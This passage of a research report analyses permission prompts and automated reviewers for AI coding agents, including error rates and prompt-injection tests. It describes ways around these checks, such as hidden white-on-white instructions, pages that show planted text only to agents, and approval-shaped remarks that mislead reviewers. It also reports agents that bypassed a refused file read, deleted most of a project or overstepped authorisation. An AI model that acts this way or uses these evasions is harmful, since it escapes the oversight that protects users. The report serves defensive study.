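A user who understands a request may still approve it because refusing would stop the work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely people checked an agent depended partly on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers warn that clients should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

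After a user refuses one action, the agent may try to reach the same result another way, and the user may then see a request that looks different but does the same thing. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that couldn't open a file with its usual reading tool could read it with a shell command. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that users be able to rule out a whole approach, not just one action.

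A hijacked agent can ask repeatedly until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven of the systems they examined for limits on repeated requests, and none had a limit within a single run. To make a refusal last longer, a client could stop the agent after several refusals or combine requests for the same action into one prompt.

Many users turn off prompts to avoid the effort of answering them. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python. Those programs can run almost any code, so allowing them gave the agent nearly the same freedom. The share of users with such shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

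In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or selected "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Some of these users may have been working on disposable machines, where skipping prompts is reasonable. Better wording would not help the rest, because they would never see the prompt.

A single inconvenience can lead someone to remove a safeguard. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off the editor's deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission limited to the duplicate files, or one that ended with the task, would have let the user finish the job with less risk.

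### Rules set in advance

Users could avoid some of this pressure by making decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

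One group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average total time |
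|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| The user, after a model had allowed some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained statistically significant, but the difference from the second did not. Setting rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because writing the rules also took time. The time saved might grow over many days.

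The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. On the simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead. Their choice was understandable because they couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

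It is less clear why this group approved more of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Yan notes that the groups can't be compared directly on this point, because people who set rules saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". People may have trusted requests more after setting rules, but the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

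The study tested overreach, where the agent itself proposes something extra, not prompt injection. A participant who approved \$12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, even though the task didn't call for it. People might refuse an attacker's request more often, since few would want to send their private files to a stranger, but an attacker can also make a request look as helpful as the insurance. The results therefore don't reliably predict how many injections people would approve, but they do show that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

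### What a prompt should show

Hossain and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, and designed their ledger around four principles. A prompt should repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, explain its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence the user can check. It should also say when evidence is missing. They tested these principles together, so their results can't show how much each one helps.

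In Task B, it would help to show the user which files the agent is about to send, the full outside address, and that the address came from the email, not the user. A prompt could present these facts in one sentence, such as "Send 14 contracts to an address that appears only in this email," which the user could judge without reading a log. Repeating the user's instruction would achieve little, because the instruction doesn't rule out sending the contracts.

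This amount of detail is practical only if prompts are rare. For changes to files, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent work first and asking the user to review the result. Their system, YoloFS, holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts it. It still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, since nobody can undo a leak. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. The changes from the other three remained in the separate area, where the user could reject them.

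A single review at the end would replace many small decisions about commands with one about their effects. The user would still have to notice any harmful change among the useful ones, and a long list of changes could be as tiring as a series of prompts. Messages and payments would still need approval beforehand.

Organisations could check whether their staff are reading approval prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft scheme for financial firms, which requires that people who approve an agent's important actions see the specific resource each action will affect. Under the scheme, a firm's claim about how much autonomy its agent has would fail if the approval records showed that staff were accepting requests reflexively. A high approval rate wouldn't be enough to show this, for the same reason that Claude Code's 97%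 approval rate isn't. A firm could get better evidence by occasionally inserting a harmless test prompt that staff should reject, as in Anthropic's experiment.

### Judging text before the agent reads it

All of these studies asked people to judge an agent's actions or its finished work. No published study appears to have tested whether users can judge a web page, email or tool result before it enters the agent's context. Response approval and endorsement both depend on that ability, and a mistake in endorsement has greater consequences.

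The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, which put some of the attacks in documents that participants could open. But the agent had already read the documents, and the participants were there to finish a task, not to inspect the text. People might do better if a client showed them a page and asked whether it contained instructions for the agent. A sentence telling an AI to forward private files would stand out in a bug report, and checking for one could be quicker than checking an itinerary.

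There is also reason to expect people to judge these requests badly, because an attacker can hide an instruction from them that the agent will still read, for instance in white letters on a white background. The user won't see the instruction if the client displays the page as it normally looks, and may have to search through thousands of lines to find it if the client displays the underlying code.

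Opening the page separately to check it may not help either. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that a malicious site could send the planted text only to AI agents and show ordinary visitors a harmless page. The client would have to show the user the same text it is about to give the agent.

A useful experiment would show people realistic pages and emails, only a few of them containing an attack, and record how many attacks they missed and how many harmless items they rejected. It would need to include hidden text, false information that contains no instructions, and emails like the one in Task B, where instructions are expected. It would also need to run long enough for people to get tired of reading.

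## Letting a model approve in the user's place

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, which is a good reason to use one. But a user who turns the reviewer on consents to having a model decide, not to each action it approves, and usually never sees those actions. For each call, the reviewer can only predict whether the user would agree, based on what they have said.

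Predicting whether the user would approve an action is easy when they have named it. If they write "force-push this branch", which means overwriting the branch's history on the server, the reviewer only has to recognise that they have already consented. The prediction is harder if they write "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), because a force-push is one way to do that but may not be one they had in mind.

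Anthropic found that its own reviewer often fails on requests like this. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as broader permission than it was. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, or one approval as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

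A tired user may approve a command without reading it, but they know what they meant. A model reviewing commands in the user's place has to guess, so it can read a command carefully, understand it, and still approve something the user would have refused.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug described on a public web page. The process then runs as follows:

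1. **Scan.** Before the page enters the agent's context, a detector checks it for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If the detector finds any, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the page.
2. **Allow rules.** The agent proposes a tool call, and the client checks it against fixed rules. Reading files and editing most files inside the project need no review, and neither do commands the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
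3. **Fast filter.** The remaining calls, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **Reasoned second stage.** If the filter blocks the call, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. It can overturn the block.
5. **Return to the user.** If the block stands, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the client goes back to asking the user.

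Most blocks therefore lead the agent to retry once and don't interrupt anyone. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which describes the current version, a blocked action doesn't run when no user is available to ask. The client now also checks some facts itself and gives them to the reviewer, such as whether any uncommitted work exists before a command that would discard it.

### A reviewer that never reads the web page

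The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic removes the results so that planted instructions can't reach the reviewer. It also removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something.

This applies context isolation only to the approver, since the model that chooses the actions still reads untrusted text. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post the project's secrets to an outside address. The reviewer never receives the file, but it has enough information to block the command, because the command would send secrets to a stranger and the user never asked for that.

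The reviewer is not fully isolated from hostile text. The agent writes its tool calls after reading that text, so the arguments can carry some of it to the reviewer. The reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that is often part of the project. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger may have written that file. Anthropic guards against a similar risk by ignoring auto-mode settings stored inside a project, since the project could otherwise supply its own allow rules.

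The reviewer also can't determine where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, the reviewer can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. Auto mode is meant to block this deletion because the user never named the job, even if the agent picked the right one. Similarly, if the agent runs a command to check whether a code repository is public, the reviewer receives the command but not its output, so the user may have to state in a message whether the repository is public.

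In Task B, the reviewer is given "do the ten things listed in this email" and then a series of calls, but never the email, so it can't check whether the email called for nine room bookings or ninety. It would probably block the transfer of the contracts, because Anthropic designed it never to approve sending private data to an untrusted outside party, whatever the user has said. That would stop the transfer whether the request came from an attacker or was a genuine one from a colleague, in which case the user would have to send the folder personally.

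*ToolFence* (2026) recovers some of the lost information by giving its reviewer a label for each argument, showing whether the value appears in the user's request, came from a named tool or was produced by the model. For the contracts, the label would show that the outside address came from the email tool. But the user did ask the agent to act on the email, so the label doesn't settle whether they wanted the contracts sent there. The reviewer can also receive short excerpts of evidence, and any excerpt taken from a tool result would reintroduce a little untrusted text.

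### When earlier words count as permission

Auto mode uses written rules to decide what the user has authorised. Anthropic describes four levels: hard denials, soft denials, exceptions and explicit user intent. Hard denials block actions such as data theft whatever the user says. Soft denials block destructive actions such as force-pushes, unless a listed exception applies or a message from the user specifically describes the action the agent is about to take.

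A general remark isn't supposed to count as approval. For example, "You can force-push" leaves the block in place because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Restrictions are easier to state, and "don't push" should be enough for the reviewer to block every push until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when the client shortens a long session. A deny rule in the settings is safer because ordinary code enforces it.

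These rules are stricter than those many people would set for a trusted assistant, and the reviewer doesn't always follow them. Anthropic's error rates from March 2026 show how the two stages reduce one kind of mistake but increase another.

| Test data | Sample | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
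| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 calls to 40, but it also let through more dangerous calls. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The data-theft figure comes from a larger sample, but models generated those attempts, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

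Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, because the reviewer couldn't see their requests. Including the messages lets the reviewer recognise consent, but it can also lead the reviewer to approve actions it should block.

In an independent test of this weakness, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Counting those edits, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked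 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The reviewer blocked about 30% of unauthorised actions and about 32% of authorised ones, so on these tasks its verdict was almost no help in judging whether an action was authorised. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, which came mostly from routine work. They also tested the first version of auto mode, within weeks of its release. Still, people often give vague instructions, and an agent that works unsupervised for hours has to interpret a lot of them.

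Even an explicit request may not amount to consent if the user doesn't know what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of its effects. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands and the agent found a safe way to finish. The median report was 0.9 KB, and the cost per task rose only from \$0.017 to \$0.019.

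In the *Ajar* (2026) experiments, the system prompt normally made the agent propose a particular call. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message as a check on their method, auto mode allowed every call they presented. The rule about explicit requests is meant to do roughly this, but it leaves users exposed when they paste in an instruction that someone else wrote, because the reviewer treats everything in the user's message as the user's own wish.

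### What zero successes in 720 attempts can rule out

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, its main evidence on prompt injection came from tests it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's announcement, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud.

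| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | All permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

If the 720 attempts on a model were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario doesn't test a different attack. If 4% of all attacks of this kind worked every time, a random sample of 72 scenarios would still miss all of them about once in 20 tries. The test is strong evidence that these particular attacks fail, and weaker evidence that similar ones would.

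The attacks in this test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode, so the result is even weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, like those who beat most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

The reviewer may also have contributed little, since most of the resistance seems to come from the models. A rate of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which would be the total if three models each faced the full 720. The reviewer would then have had only about two attacks to stop. Even if it had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the runs without auto mode, assuming equal numbers of runs with and without it. Anthropic itself advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model, since the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

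The Codex results are more useful for judging what approval controls can add, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often. The two rates correspond to about 137 successful attacks in Full Access mode and 42 with Auto-review, a drop of nearly 70%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the reviewer either, because Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the new version may have a different rate.

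Other tests of auto mode have found successful attacks. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic never saw, so the improvement did not come only from patching known cases.

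On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in it. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) gives the claimed success rate as 80%. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists the counts for the different versions as three of five, three of five and four of five. Samples this small leave the true rate very uncertain, but they show that the attack works. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

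Rehberger's result and Trajectory Labs' zero in 720 can both be right, because Trajectory Labs' set didn't include his attack. The attack may not count as prompt injection, though that makes no difference to the user. A reader pointed out to Willison that the agent never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed.

Before this attack appeared, Willison had objected that a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. That rate would be good against an agent's occasional mistakes, but an attacker who finds a command the reviewer misses can reuse it against every user. After Rehberger's report, Willison agreed with him that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that attackers might target.

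### Other automated reviewers

Several other coding agents now have reviewers. They differ mainly in how many calls they check and in what a refusal leads to.

| Reviewer | Calls it checks | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Calls that fixed rules don't settle | The agent tries another way; the user decides after repeated blocks |
| Codex, Auto-review | Calls that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly requests to go outside the sandbox | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user; repeated refusals end the turn |
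| Cursor, Auto-review | Calls that an allow list or sandbox doesn't cover | The agent tries another way; some refusals reach the user |
| VS Code, Assisted permissions | Each tool call | The user decides |

Codex runs most actions inside its sandbox, without sending them to the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7, and the agent had to stop and ask the user in only 3 cases.

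OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, reads tool results. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists user messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs among the reviewer's inputs, and the reviewer can also run read-only checks. It can therefore often find out where an address or file name came from, but planted text can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own testing that attackers could mislead it into approving commands.

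In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data. If it had caught 99.3% of the attacks that worked in Full Access mode in Trajectory Labs' test, about one would have succeeded, but 42 did. Most likely, the two sets of attacks were different, or many of the calls never reached the reviewer. Auto-review checks only actions that need approval, so a harmful call that the settings already allow runs without review.

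OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved, which shows that it rarely blocks requests people would allow. The figure would measure the reviewer's accuracy only if the staff had read each request, and the previous section gives reasons to doubt that people do.

In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which treats the user's explicit approval as evidence and can still refuse. This makes sense for a company that wants to stop its employees from being talked into something, but it is odd to say that a reviewer that can overrule the user is acting in the user's place.

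VS Code's Assisted permissions stay closer to ordinary consent. A model evaluates each call, and any call it doesn't approve goes to the user. The feature is off by default and comes with a warning that it doesn't replace the user's judgement. Users see fewer prompts, and they might read them more carefully because each one is for a call the model didn't approve. Nobody seems to have tested this.

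Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project before it decides, so it can check what a script does before letting it run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the calls it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how often it allows calls it should have blocked, so these figures show how convenient the reviewer is but not how safe. Alibaba's Qwen Code has much the same design as Claude Code. According to its documentation, *Auto Mode*, it also uses a fast stage followed by a reasoned one and suspends overly broad allow rules.

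### Beyond coding, and high-stakes work

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The test results it had published covered only Claude Code. Anthropic lets most file edits through without review because programmers can usually undo a bad edit with version control, but an email or a payment is much harder to undo.

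Anthropic took a different approach in Claude Duet, an assistant it unveiled the same month that works across a user's email, calendar and other accounts. A model can approve routine steps, but the user must approve actions taken in their name. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Duet needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. According to Inc. Russia, Duet uses the same reviewer as Claude Code, but it also shows the user each message, payment, signature or deletion and waits for consent. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user agrees.

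Even some customers Anthropic chose to feature have made similar exceptions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineering manager at Garner Health describes setting auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens."

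Anthropic likewise recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, and it warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. It also found that people miss most dangerous commands, but a user who switches to manual approval for a few important commands may well be more alert than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. The advice still depends on the user recognising high-stakes work before the agent starts it. In Task B, the user would have to suspect that an email about room bookings might also ask for the contracts.
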